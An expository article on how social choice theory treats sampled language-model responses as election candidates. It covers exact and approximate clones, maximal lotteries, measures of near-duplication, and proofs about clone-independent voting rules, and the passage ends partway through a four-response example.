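# Approximate clones and semantic equivalence among sampled language-model responses

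## Sampled responses as candidates, and what an exact clone is

A language model samples each answer from a probability distribution over texts, so running the same prompt several times produces different answers. Developers ask people which of these answers they prefer and use the judgements to train the model further. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision, this step is an election in which the answers are the candidates and the people are the voters. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, and some voting rules have been proven to give the other candidates the same results when a clone is added or removed. Paraphrased answers resemble clones but meet the definition only roughly, because it depends on how voters rank the answers rather than on whether the texts mean the same thing.

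Suppose we sample four answers to the prompt "What could I cook for a friend on Saturday?" The first recommends a mushroom risotto, since it needs one pan and forty minutes. The second recommends a risotto with mushrooms and gives the same reasons in a different order. The third recommends roast chicken and the fourth a lentil curry. If the two risotto answers count separately when people vote, the outcome depends on how often the model happened to produce that idea. If they count as one, somebody has to decide that they are the same answer, and people can no longer express a preference between the two wordings. Another option is to leave all four on the ballot and choose a voting rule whose result does not depend on the duplication.

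### From sampled texts to an election

A *response* is one text sampled from a model for a given prompt. An *annotator* is a person, or a model standing in for one, who compares or ranks responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats responses as candidates and annotators as voters. Its basic quantity is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. Most training pipelines collect little beyond these pairwise preferences, since annotators pick the better of two responses, and when they rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

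The set of candidates can include responses that no one has sampled. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) counts every possible response up to a maximum length as a candidate. On this account, the trained model is the outcome of the vote, because it assigns a probability to each response and training has made those probabilities depend on the annotators' preferences. Choosing the winner by random draw would be hard to defend in an election for public office, but a language model already samples its answers.

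Duplicates arise much more easily among sampled responses than in politics, where somebody has to nominate a second candidate. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, describe an organisation that votes on drafts of its guiding principles, where anyone can submit a near-copy of an existing draft. A language model can produce duplicates without anyone intending it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model's probability often concentrates around a few meanings and styles, so repeated sampling returns one substantive answer in many forms that differ in wording, order of explanation or length. The number of forms of each answer on the ballot therefore depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what the annotators want. Developers can often find and merge identical strings, but *near-duplicates*, responses whose wording or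 meaning almost matches another's, are harder to handle.

### What makes two responses exact clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined clones in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987). A set of two or more candidates, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks any outside candidate between two of its members or level with one of them. Likewise, two responses x and x′ are *exact clones* if every annotator ranks them next to each other.

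This definition does not require x and x′ to be equally good. Every annotator may prefer the first risotto answer to the second, and the two are still exact clones as long as nobody ranks the chicken or the curry between them. Annotators also don't have to agree on where the pair ranks, so one may put both risotto answers at the top while another puts both at the bottom. Berker and colleagues describe a later, stricter definition by Jean-François Laslier, under which every voter must be indifferent between the members of a clone set. The results about maximal lotteries below use the looser definition, which suits sampled responses better because annotators who read two paraphrases side by side will often prefer one.

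Tideman chose the definition to capture closeness. He argued that if it holds, the rankings are consistent with the clones lying arbitrarily close together in some space in which the voters locate all the candidates. This shows only that the clones could be close. With a single annotator, any two responses ranked next to each other are clones, whatever their content. A roast chicken and a lentil curry would be clones if every annotator happened to rank them side by side, so exact cloning doesn't test whether two responses mean the same thing. Whether two responses are clones also depends on what else is on the ballot, because a fifth response can be ranked between two that were adjacent among four.

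### Independence of clones and composition consistency

Tideman opened his paper with a school election in which he ran for class treasurer at age twelve. His opponent was Michelle, and he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If all of Charlotte's supporters ranked Michelle second and all of Michelle's ranked Charlotte second, the two were clones, and Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race. This effect is called vote splitting, and it occurs here because *plurality* counts only first choices.

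*Independence of clones* rules out the stratagem by setting two conditions on the removal of one member of a clone set from the ballot. A member of the set must win before the removal if and only if a remaining member wins after it, and a candidate outside the set must win before the removal if and only if that candidate wins after it. For a rule that returns probabilities, the corresponding condition, which later authors call cloning consistency, is that each outside candidate's probability stays the same, and therefore so does the clone set's total.

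Those conditions don't determine which clone should win. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier (1996), in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions*, introduced a stronger requirement that does, called *composition consistency*. The rule must give the same result as a two-stage choice, in which it first treats each clone set as a single candidate and then chooses within the winning set. If the rule assigns probabilities, and the clone set B receives p(B) in the first stage while x receives q(x) when the members of B compete only with each other, then x must end up with p(B) · q(x). Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, illustrate this with a candidate a and a clone pair b, b′. Suppose a rule gives a and the pair one half each in the first stage, and gives b two thirds and b′ one third when only those two compete. Composition consistency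 then requires 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′.

Every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones, and Berker and colleagues show by example that the converse fails. Twelve voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| 2 | a₂ | a₁ | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a₂ | a₁ |
| 3 | c | a₂ | a₁ | b |

The pair a₁, a₂ is a clone set. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the next choice, drops a₂ in the first round and elects a₁. It also elects a₁ when a₂ is not on the ballot, as independence of clones requires. But nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁, so a composition-consistent rule that decides two-candidate contests by majority would have to elect a₂ if it selected this clone set. When the clones are paraphrases, independence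 keeps the number of risotto answers from affecting whether the chicken or the curry wins, and composition consistency also ranks the better-written risotto answer above the other.

### Margins, Borda count and maximal lotteries

The *majority margin* M(x, z) is the share of annotators who prefer x to z minus the share who prefer z to x. It lies between −1 and 1, and M(z, x) = −M(x, z). If x and x′ are exact clones, each annotator who prefers x to z also prefers x′ to z, so the two have the same margin against every other response. But two responses can have equal margins without being exact clones. For example, if one annotator's ranking from best to worst is x, z, x′ and another's is x′, z, x, then x and x′ both have a margin of zero against z, even though each annotator ranks z between them. Comparison data that contain only the shares for each pair therefore cannot establish that two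 responses are exact clones.

In the *Borda count*, each annotator ranks all m responses and gives m − k points to the response in place k. The response with the highest total wins. A response's Borda score is proportional to the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response chosen at random. Under idealised conditions, the usual method of learning a reward from comparisons orders responses by this score.

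A *lottery* is a probability distribution over responses. A lottery p is *maximal* if no other lottery beats it in expected majority margin, meaning that for any lottery q, the average of M(y, y′) is at least zero when y is drawn from p and y′ from q. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game. Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the first wins from the second the margin of her response over his. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists, and a linear program can find it. If one response beats all the others head to head (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. The lottery mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner, typically because the majorities form a cycle.

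Maximal lotteries matter for language models because one family of training methods is designed to find them. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model by playing it against rival models, with annotators' preferences between their responses as the payoff. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, for a fixed prompt and a finite set of responses, the equilibrium of this game is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that, in deployment, the method also penalises moving away from a reference model. The penalised game has its own equilibrium, and the theorems about exact clones concern the game without the penalty.

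### One response duplicated exactly

In the dinner example, let x be the first risotto answer, x′ its paraphrase, y the chicken and z the curry. Suppose nine annotators rank them as follows.

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | x′ | y | z |
| 1 | x′ | x | y | z |
| 3 | y | z | x | x′ |
| 3 | z | x | x′ | y |

Before x′ is added, the candidates are x, y and z. Six of the nine annotators prefer x to y, six prefer y to z, and six prefer z to x. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other by a margin of 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors, so the only maximal lottery gives each response probability 1/3.

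The ballot now also includes x′, an exact clone of x that eight of the nine annotators like less. The two risotto answers, x and x′, have total probability s. A maximal lottery must not lose to y or z on average, so (s − p(z))/3 ≥ 0 and (p(y) − s)/3 ≥ 0, which together give p(y) ≥ s ≥ p(z). It must not lose to x either. Its average margin against x is (p(z) − p(y))/3 − (7/9)·p(x′), where 7/9 is the margin of x over x′. This can be non-negative only if p(z) ≥ p(y), so p(y), s and p(z) are each 1/3, and p(x′) is zero. The pair still has a total probability of 1/3, all of it on x, the wording that the majority prefers.

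The first two conditions contain only the sum s because x and x′ have the same margin against the chicken and the same margin against the curry. The split of probability between x and x′ therefore does not affect either condition.

Other rules treat the same nine ballots differently. In the table below, random dictatorship picks one annotator at random and selects that annotator's first choice.

| Rule | Ballot x, y, z | Ballot x, x′, y, z |
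|---|---|---|
| Plurality, first places | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 3, 3: y and z tie for the win |
| Borda count, points | 9, 9, 9 | 17, 10, 12, 15: x wins |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/9, 1/9, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Maximal lottery | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 |

Under plurality, the paraphrase takes a first-place vote from the original, and risotto drops out of a three-way tie. Under Borda, the paraphrase breaks the same tie in the original's favor, because most annotators rank x′ directly below x, which gives x an extra point from each of them. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022) call plurality "clone-negative" and Borda "clone-positive" for this reason in *Obvious Independence of Clones*. A developer who samples more risotto answers therefore hurts risotto under plurality and helps it under Borda, even though no annotator has changed her mind.

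Random dictatorship keeps the pair's total at 1/3, but it fails composition consistency because it divides that third using only the three annotators who put risotto first and ignores which wording the other six prefer. On the pair alone, it would give 8/9 to x.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 artificial comparisons among the words red, blue and green, generated from a population whose majorities formed such a cycle. The model produced each colour about 33 per cent of the time after training with a self-play method from the Nash learning family, but almost always produced green after standard training against a learned reward. These results agree well with theory. However, the three one-word options included no paraphrases, so the experiment tests only how training handles cycles, and the claim that Nash learning also neutralises clones rests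 on the mathematics.

### Why maximal lotteries in particular

Several rules are independent of clones, and maximal lotteries are not the only composition-consistent way of assigning probabilities. Cubing each margin in the game gives a different rule that is also composition-consistent. Brandl and colleagues single out maximal lotteries by adding a condition about annotators. *Population consistency* requires that if two separate groups of annotators would each choose the same lottery, the merged group must be able to choose it too. Among rules that meet a few background conditions, such as continuity and ties being rare, only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency.

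The two requirements conflict when a rule may not randomise. Borda satisfies population consistency but not independence of clones. Ranked pairs, which Tideman designed to handle clones, violates population consistency. Brandl and colleagues prove that no non-probabilistic rule within their framework has both properties, even if independence of clones replaces composition consistency. Given the background conditions, a developer who wants both properties therefore needs a rule that uses lotteries.

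The original theorem described an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and allowed only rational probabilities. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend it to the usual setting with a finite number of individual voters, using a weaker continuity condition and real-valued probabilities. They also show that the result needs an infinite supply of possible candidates. With a finite supply of five or more, some other rule satisfies both requirements and returns every maximal lottery, plus further lotteries at certain profiles. The supply of texts is finite when their length is capped, so the uniqueness claim does not strictly apply to the set-up of Maura-Rivero and colleagues. This matters little for duplicates, because the other half of the theorem, that maximal lotteries satisfy composition consistency, is what protects the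 chicken and the curry. That half follows from fairly simple algebra for any finite ballot.

A more serious restriction is that the definition must hold for every annotator. Suppose that one of the three annotators in the bottom row of the dinner ballots finds the paraphrase so clumsy that she moves it below the chicken. She now ranks z, x, y, x′. The two risotto answers are no longer exact clones, their margins against the chicken differ by 2/9, and neither independence of clones nor composition consistency constrains the result. Neither would constrain it even if she were one annotator in nine thousand. Halpern and colleagues report that near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery no matter how close the approximation is, although exact duplicates cannot.

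## Ways to measure how close two responses are to being clones

Two responses are not exact clones if even one annotator separates them, but a pair separated by one annotator in nine thousand is closer to being clones than a pair separated by one in nine. Measuring this closeness requires a number that is zero for exact clones and grows as annotators separate the pair. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which can give very different results for the same two responses. Most require full rankings, one requires only pairwise comparisons, and one uses only the texts.

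### Counting annotators and counting swaps

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, defines two measures for rankings. Write σᵢ(x) for the place of response x in annotator i's ranking, so that σᵢ(x) = 1 if she puts it first. She ranks x and x′ next to each other exactly when |σᵢ(x) − σᵢ(x′)| = 1. With n annotators, x and x′ are *α-deletion clones* if

α ≥ (1/n) · (the number of annotators i with |σᵢ(x) − σᵢ(x′)| > 1).

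This means that removing a share α of the annotators leaves a group for whom x and x′ are exact clones. People usually quote the smallest α that works, which is 1/9 for the dinner ballots with one dissenter and 1/9000 for the larger group.

A drawback of α is that it takes no account of how far apart the dissenters place the two responses. Delemazure compares two electorates. In one, 70 per cent of the annotators rank the pair together and the other 30 per cent rank one response first and the other last. In the second, only 60 per cent rank them together, but the other 40 per cent put them first and third. The first electorate has the lower α, 0.3 against 0.4, yet the pair is arguably closer in the second. His other measure reflects this. The responses x and x′ are *β-swap clones* if

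β ≥ (1/n) · Σᵢ (|σᵢ(x) − σᵢ(x′)| − 1).

The term in brackets is the number of responses that annotator i ranks between the two, which is also the number of swaps of neighbouring responses needed to make the two adjacent in her ranking. On a ballot of ten responses, β is 2.4 for the first electorate and 0.4 for the second.

The measures can also disagree within a single electorate. In another of Delemazure's examples, ten annotators rank 100 responses.

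| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a₂, a₁, a₃, …, a₁₀₀ |
| 4 | a₁, a₂, a₃, …, a₁₀₀ |
| 1 | a₁, a₃, a₁₀₀, …, a₂ |

Only the last annotator separates a₁ from a₂, so α = 0.1. But she puts 98 responses between them, so β = 98/10 = 9.8. Four annotators separate a₁ from a₃, each by a single response, so α and β are both 0.4 for that pair. The closest partner of a₁ is therefore a₂ if we count annotators and a₃ if we count swaps.

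An annotator who separates a pair puts at least one and at most m − 2 responses between them, where m is the number of responses on the ballot. The smallest values of α and β therefore satisfy α ≤ β ≤ (m − 2)α. They are equal on a ballot of three, but on a ballot of 100, β can be as much as 98 times α, as it is for a₁ and a₂.

### What counts as close

The values of α and β mean little unless we know how many responses were ranked. Delemazure proves that for m responses, the average of α over all pairs is (m − 2)/m and the average of β is (m − 2)/3, whatever the rankings. For α, a ranking contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, of which m − 1 are neighbours. Neighbours therefore make up 2/m of the pairs, and each annotator separates the remaining (m − 2)/m. For β, the number of responses lying between two others, added up over all pairs, is m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 in any ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs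 gives (m − 2)/3.

On a ballot of four responses, the averages are 0.5 for α and 0.67 for β. On a ballot of ten, they are 0.8 and 2.67, and on a ballot of 100, they are 0.98 and 32.67. An α of 0.4 is therefore unremarkable among four responses but very low among 100.

These averages are the same however people vote, whether annotators agree on everything or rank at random. If some pairs are closer than average, others must therefore be further apart. Every ballot must also contain at least one pair with α no higher than the average. With four responses, some pair is adjacent in at least half of the rankings, even if the responses recommend four unrelated dishes.

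Which measure is more useful depends on how the annotators differ. Suppose they all give the same ranking of thirty responses. The responses in first and third place have only one response between them, but their α is 1, which is worse than the average of 0.93. Their β is also 1, but the average β is 9.33. When annotators agree this closely, α is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so β is much more informative. But α is much more informative when most annotators rank with care and a few fill in the lower half of a long ballot at random, because each careless ranking adds at most 1/n to α but can add up to (m − 2)/n to β.

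### Groups larger than a pair

Sampling often produces near-duplicates in groups of more than two, and a measure designed for pairs can then be misleading. Suppose a ballot contains ten paraphrases of the risotto answer, and every annotator ranks them in ten consecutive places, in any order. The ten form a perfect clone set. But the averages above also apply inside the group, with m = 10, so a typical pair of paraphrases has α = 0.8 and β = 2.67, even though only other paraphrases separate the two.

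Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, relax the definition for a whole group X of at most b responses. They call X a *q-approximate clone* if the highest and lowest places each annotator gives to members of X differ by at most q + b − 1. When X has exactly b members, each annotator can rank at most q other responses among them. Delemazure uses "approximate" more broadly, for both of his measures. A *w-independent clone* is a group that at least w annotators rank consecutively, while the other annotators may rank its members anywhere. For a pair, this is equivalent to being α-deletion clones with α = 1 − w/n.

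The q-approximate definition allows every annotator only a small deviation, so one unusual ranking can violate it. In the example with 100 responses, a₁ and a₃ satisfy it with q = 1, but a₁ and a₂ need q = 98 because of a single annotator. The independent definition allows a minority of annotators to deviate by any amount.

*Subelection clones* meet a stricter requirement: when the whole ballot is divided into groups, the same w annotators must rank every group consecutively. Suppose six annotators rank two risotto answers and two curry answers. Annotators 1 to 4 keep the risottos together, and annotators 3 to 6 keep the curries together. Each pair is an independent clone with w = 4, but as subelection clones the two pairs only reach w = 2, because only annotators 3 and 4 keep both pairs together. This matters to a developer who wants to replace each pair with a single entry, since only those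 two annotators' rankings translate directly into a ranking of risotto against curry.

Checking whether a given group meets one of these definitions only requires counting, but searching for such groups can be much harder. The table gives the results of Faliszewski and colleagues. "Polynomial" means the running time grows moderately with the size of the ballot. "NP-complete" means no known algorithm is fast on every large instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

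| Task | q-approximate | w-independent | Subelection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one group of a given size | NP-complete | Polynomial | Defined only for a full division |
| Divide the ballot into a limited number of groups of at most two | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| The same with groups of at most three | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Independent clones are easy to find because each one appears as an unbroken stretch in at least one annotator's ranking. An algorithm can check every stretch of every ranking and count how many other annotators keep the same responses together. A q-approximate clone of b responses need not appear as a stretch in any ranking. It only requires that no annotator places any two of its members more than q + b − 1 places apart. Finding b such responses resembles finding b people at a party who all know each other, which is a standard hard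 problem.

These problems are easier when the imperfection is small. Faliszewski and colleagues give algorithms for q-approximate clones, both for finding a group and for dividing the ballot, whose running time rises steeply with q but only moderately with the number of responses. Subelection clones are manageable when there are few annotators, because a program can try every subset of annotators. Independent clones probably have no such shortcut, since dividing a ballot into groups of at most three remains NP-complete with only 14 annotators. For large instances, they recommend heuristic methods such as integer-programming solvers. A developer who shows annotators four or six responses can try every grouping.

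A measure by Berker and colleagues also takes groups into account. They define the distance between two candidates as |K| − 1, where K is the smallest clone set that contains both. Any two of the ten consecutive paraphrases are at most 9 apart, however long the rest of the ballot is. But because K must be a perfect clone set, a change in one annotator's ranking can greatly increase the distance. In the dinner ballots, the two risotto answers are at distance 1. After the one annotator moves the paraphrase below the chicken, the smallest clone set that contains both is the entire ballot, and the distance rises to 3, the largest value possible with four responses.

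On some ballots, annotators only mark the responses they approve of. For these ballots, *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting* (Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2026) counts the voters who approve exactly one of the two candidates being compared.

### The margin gap

Single comparisons made by different people give the majority margin M(x, z) but not the responses that any one annotator would rank between x and x′. The *margin gap* needs only the margins:

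ε = the maximum over z of |M(x, z) − M(x′, z)|,

where z runs over all responses other than x and x′. It lies between 0 and 2. The margin between x and x′ themselves does not enter, so annotators may unanimously prefer one of the two wordings.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) use margins of this kind for leaderboards, where the candidates are whole language models. They describe clones as candidates with identical margins against all others, which is the case ε = 0. They also define a *weaker clone*, whose margin against each opponent is no higher than the original's. This second definition does not measure closeness, since a weaker clone can be much worse than the original and its ε may therefore be large.

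If α is small, the margin gap has to be small too. Let sᵢ(x, z) be 1 if annotator i prefers x to z and −1 if she prefers z to x. The margin M(x, z) is the average of these numbers over all annotators, so M(x, z) − M(x′, z) is the average of sᵢ(x, z) − sᵢ(x′, z). That difference is zero for an annotator who ranks z above both responses or below both. It is 2 or −2 for an annotator who ranks z between them. Writing δ(z) for the share of annotators who rank z between x and x′, we get

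|M(x, z) − M(x′, z)| ≤ 2δ(z) ≤ 2α.

The second inequality holds because everyone who ranks z between the two also separates them. Adding up δ(z) over all z gives the average number of responses between x and x′, which is β. Therefore

Σ |M(x, z) − M(x′, z)| ≤ 2β,

where the sum is over all z.

Both bounds are exact in the example with 100 responses. The margins of a₁ and a₂ differ by 0.2 against each of the other 98 responses, for a sum of 19.6, or 2 × 9.8. The margins of a₁ and a₃ differ by 0.8 against a₂ and are equal against the other 97. So ε is 0.2 for a₁ and a₂, which have the large β, and 0.8 for a₁ and a₃, which have the small β. A low β guarantees a low total difference, but all of that difference may be against one rival, which could affect the outcome of a close contest.

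The bounds do not work in reverse. If equal numbers of annotators rank the responses x, z, x′ and x′, z, x, then ε = 0 but α = β = 1. On a longer ballot, if half the annotators rank x first and x′ last and the other half do the opposite, ε is still 0 and β reaches its maximum of m − 2, whatever the order of the other responses. This could happen with a recipe for steak and a recipe for tofu if half the annotators eat meat and half are vegan.

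Comparison data can therefore show that two responses are far from being clones, but not that they are close. A gap of 0.4 implies that at least a fifth of the annotators separate the pair, whereas a gap of zero is compatible with any α. A developer can resolve this without collecting full rankings by asking the same annotator to compare both x and x′ with z. If she prefers one of them to z and z to the other, she ranks z between them. Repeating this with many annotators gives an estimate of δ(z), and summing δ(z) over z gives β.

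Asking the same people also reduces noise. Suppose 100 annotators compare x with z, a different 100 compare x′ with z, and both true margins are near zero. The estimated difference then has a standard error of about 0.14. Since ε is the largest of many such differences, its estimate will usually be too high, and even exact clones would seem to have a gap. Missing comparisons can produce the opposite error. Khalaf and colleagues set the margin to zero when nobody has compared two candidates, so if neither response has been compared with z, their gap against it is zero by convention.

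Despite these weaknesses, ε is a natural measure for maximal lotteries, because these depend only on the margins. For rules that use whole rankings, such as the single transferable vote, ε leaves out information that can decide the winner.

### A ballot with five annotators

In a smaller example, x and x′ are again the two risotto answers, a is the chicken and b is the curry. Five annotators rank them as follows.

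| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x′ | a | b |
| 2 | x′ | x | a | b |
| 3 | a | x | x′ | b |
| 4 | b | x′ | x | a |
| 5 | x | a | x′ | b |

Only annotator 5 ranks another response between the two risotto answers, and she ranks just one there, so α = β = 0.2. Four of the five annotators prefer x to the chicken, a margin of 0.6, while three of the five prefer x′ to it, a margin of 0.2. Both risotto answers have a margin of 0.6 against the curry. The margin gap is therefore 0.4, or 2α, and the gaps add up to 0.4, or 2β.

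The risotto answers look fairly close, with averages of 0.5 and 0.67 on a ballot of four, but the first risotto answer and the chicken look exactly as close. Annotators 2 to 5 rank x and a next to each other, and annotator 1 puts only x′ between them, so α and β are again 0.2. The margins of x and a differ by 0.4 against x′ and by nothing against the curry, so ε is also the same. No measure based on this pair's α, β or ε can distinguish the paraphrase from the different dish. Such coincidences are common when ballots are short and there are few annotators. If five annotators ranked four responses at random, any given pair would be exact clones with probability 1/32.

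The three measures also don't show which election with exact clones the ballot approximates. One swap in annotator 5's ranking brings the risotto answers together, and it can move the chicken either down or up. Moving it down gives both risotto answers a margin of 0.6 against the chicken, moving it up gives both 0.2, and deleting her ranking instead gives both 0.5. All three repairs are equally legitimate, and a voting rule may give different results for them.

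Now suppose that a sixth annotator ranks x′, a, x, b. She also separates the risotto answers, so α and β rise from 0.2 to 0.33. But she orders them the opposite way from annotator 5, so the two annotators' effects on the gap in margins cancel. Each risotto answer now has a margin of 0.33 against the chicken, and the gap falls from 0.4 to zero. The new ranking therefore moves the pair further from being clones as measured by α and β, but closer as measured by the gap.

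### When another response joins the ballot

Like exact cloning, all these measures depend on which other responses the developer sampled. Adding a response can raise α, β and ε but cannot lower them. For ε, this is because the maximum is taken over one more z.

The change can be drastic. Suppose every annotator ranks x directly above x′, so the two are exact clones. The model then produces a third risotto answer, x″, which every annotator finds slightly clumsier than x and slightly better than x′. Every annotator now ranks x, x″, x′, so α and β both go from 0 to 1. No annotator ranks x″ above x and all of them rank it above x′, so ε goes from 0 to 2, its maximum. The annotators' rankings of the original responses have not changed, and the three risotto answers together form a perfect clone set.

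Group definitions help when the new response is another near-duplicate. If at least w of the n annotators rank a group X consecutively, the margins of any two members against a response outside the group differ by at most 2(1 − w/n), however many members X has. Group definitions don't help when the new response is a different answer, such as a mushroom pasta, that some annotators rank between two wordings.

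As Halpern and colleagues point out, the candidate set is only a sample from a much larger space of possible responses. A measured α therefore describes a pair of responses on a particular ballot and does not carry over to the next batch of samples. If the candidates included every text up to some length, hardly any pair would be clones, because annotators would have countless variants of the risotto answer to rank between the two.

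### Distance between the texts

A measure of closeness that does not use rankings avoids this dependence. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, represent each response as a vector of features and measure the distance between vectors. For texts, they suggest the Euclidean distance between embeddings, vectors that a neural network produces so that similar texts should receive similar vectors. Their example of an approximate clone is a response in which a synonym replaces one adjective. They use the distance to state the condition that adding a response very close to an existing one should barely change the scores learned in reward learning.

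The distance between x and x′ stays the same whatever else is on the ballot, and it is available before anyone has compared anything. But it has consequences for voting only if annotators value similar texts similarly. Procaccia and colleagues assume that each annotator i has a reward rᵢ(x) for every response and that there is a constant K with

|rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two vectors. They also assume that annotators choose with some randomness. Annotator i prefers x to z with probability 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(z))), which is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

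Together these assumptions limit the margin gap ε. The slope of the probability curve is at most 1/4, so replacing x with x′ changes the probability of beating z by at most K‖x − x′‖/4. A margin is twice a probability minus one, so ε ≤ K‖x − x′‖/2. If K‖x − x′‖ is 0.1, no margin differs by more than 0.05.

This argument depends on the randomness. Suppose instead that annotators always choose the response with the higher reward, and that everyone assigns 1.00 to x, 0.99 to x′ and 0.995 to the chicken. The two risotto answers have almost identical rewards, but every annotator chooses x over the chicken and the chicken over x′, so ε is 2.

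The argument also does not limit α. If every response on a ballot has the same reward and annotators rank them at random, the expected α for any pair is (m − 2)/m. This holds even for two responses with the same vector, whose true margin gap is zero. A short distance between texts therefore supports a claim about margins, under assumptions about how people choose, but does not ensure that individual annotators will rank the texts next to each other.

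The constant K is also unknown in practice, and a small edit can change rewards greatly. If one risotto recipe calls for chanterelles and the other for death caps, their embeddings may be close even though every annotator rewards them very differently. The assumption can still hold, but only with a K so large that the bound is useless. Conversely, distant texts can be exact clones. Berker and colleagues give the example of two extremists from opposite ends of politics who are clones because all voters rank them at the bottom.

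Measuring distance also requires someone to choose the features and the metric, which rankings do not, and two embedding models may give different neighbours for the same response. Halpern and colleagues observe that a developer who relies on such a metric has to specify when two responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

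## Proofs about deterministic voting rules with imperfect clones

A *deterministic* voting rule always returns the same result for the same ballots, so a response either wins or does not. The guarantee that some of these rules give for exact clones therefore cannot weaken gradually, as it ideally would, as α, the share of annotators who separate a pair, grows. Delemazure instead looks for a threshold, some α above zero below which removing a near-clone never changes who wins. He proves that the best-known clone-independent rules have no such threshold once the ballot holds four responses, although there are useful exceptions.

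### A strong and a weak axiom

A rule is *independent of α-deletion clones* if Tideman's two conditions for exact clones also hold for every pair x, y of α-deletion clones. When we remove either clone, each response outside the pair must win exactly when it won before, and the remaining clone must win exactly when x or y won before. Independence of β-swap clones is defined the same way.

The *weak* version requires only that at least one of the two removals leaves the outcome unchanged in this sense. It rules out mutual spoilers, where either of two risotto answers would win without the other but both lose when they appear together. It still allows a one-way spoiler, where the first risotto answer loses because of the second, provided the second would also lose if the first were removed.

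Under the strong axiom, a developer who filters out near-duplicates before the vote can safely drop either risotto answer. The weak axiom guarantees only that at least one of the two is safe to drop, and the developer may need the complete rankings to find out which.

### Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze

*Instant runoff*, the single transferable vote with one winner, eliminates the response with the fewest first places in each round and transfers its ballots. Tideman proved that it is independent of exact clones by tracking these transfers. When the rule eliminates a clone, each of its ballots passes to another clone, if any remain. The last clone therefore ends up with the same ballots however many clones there were at the start.

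*Ranked Pairs* sorts the head-to-head contests by the size of the majority. Starting with the largest, it accepts each result unless that would create a cycle with the results it has already accepted. The response at the top of the final ranking wins. Berker and colleagues note that if some majorities are the same size, and every response that wins under some order of the tied contests counts as a winner, the rule is not fully independent of exact clones. Zavist and Tideman (1989) fixed this with a special tie-breaking rule in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*.

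*Schulze's rule* compares chains of majority victories, such as x beating z and z beating y. A chain's strength is its smallest margin of victory. A response wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) includes a proof that the rule is independent of clones.

If one response beats each of the others head to head, it is the Condorcet winner, and Ranked Pairs and Schulze always elect it. Instant runoff sometimes does not, which Tideman considered a serious shortcoming.

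### Why the strong axiom fails

Delemazure needs only three responses to defeat the strong axiom. The number k can be as large as we like.

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | a | b | c |
| k | c | b | a |
| 1 | a | c | b |

All annotators rank b and c next to each other, so they are exact clones. Only the last annotator separates a from b, so α for that pair is 1/(2k + 1). Head to head, a beats b, a beats c, and c beats b, each by k + 1 votes to k.

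Suppose that a rule satisfies the strong axiom for this α and follows the majority whenever only two responses remain. Some response must win, and each possibility leads to a contradiction:

- If b wins, we remove b, and its exact clone c must then win. But a beats c.
- If c wins, we remove c, and b must then win. But a beats b.
- If a wins, we remove a, and its near-clone b must then win. But c beats b.

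The first two steps use only exact clones to show that a clone-independent rule that follows the majority between two responses must elect a. The third step uses the approximate pair. Since α falls towards zero as k grows, no such rule satisfies the strong axiom for any α above zero. With three responses, α and β are equal, so the proof also covers β-swap clones.

The argument excludes almost every rule anyone would use, but not one that always declares a tie between all the responses. The axiom is demanding here because the last annotator ranks a first and b last, so b is a poor substitute for a in her view, and her vote decides all three contests. Delemazure does not find the result very surprising. The failure also depends on removing the winner. If we remove b instead, a still wins, so this example does not violate the weak axiom.

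### Four responses and 401 annotators

The weak axiom also fails with four responses. For instant runoff, Delemazure gives a family of examples in which the share of annotators who separate the pair can be as small as we like. In the version below, a and b are two risotto answers, c is the curry and d is the chicken.

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | a | b | c | d |
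| 99 | b | a | c | d |
| 99 | d | a | b | c |
| 100 | c | d | a | b |
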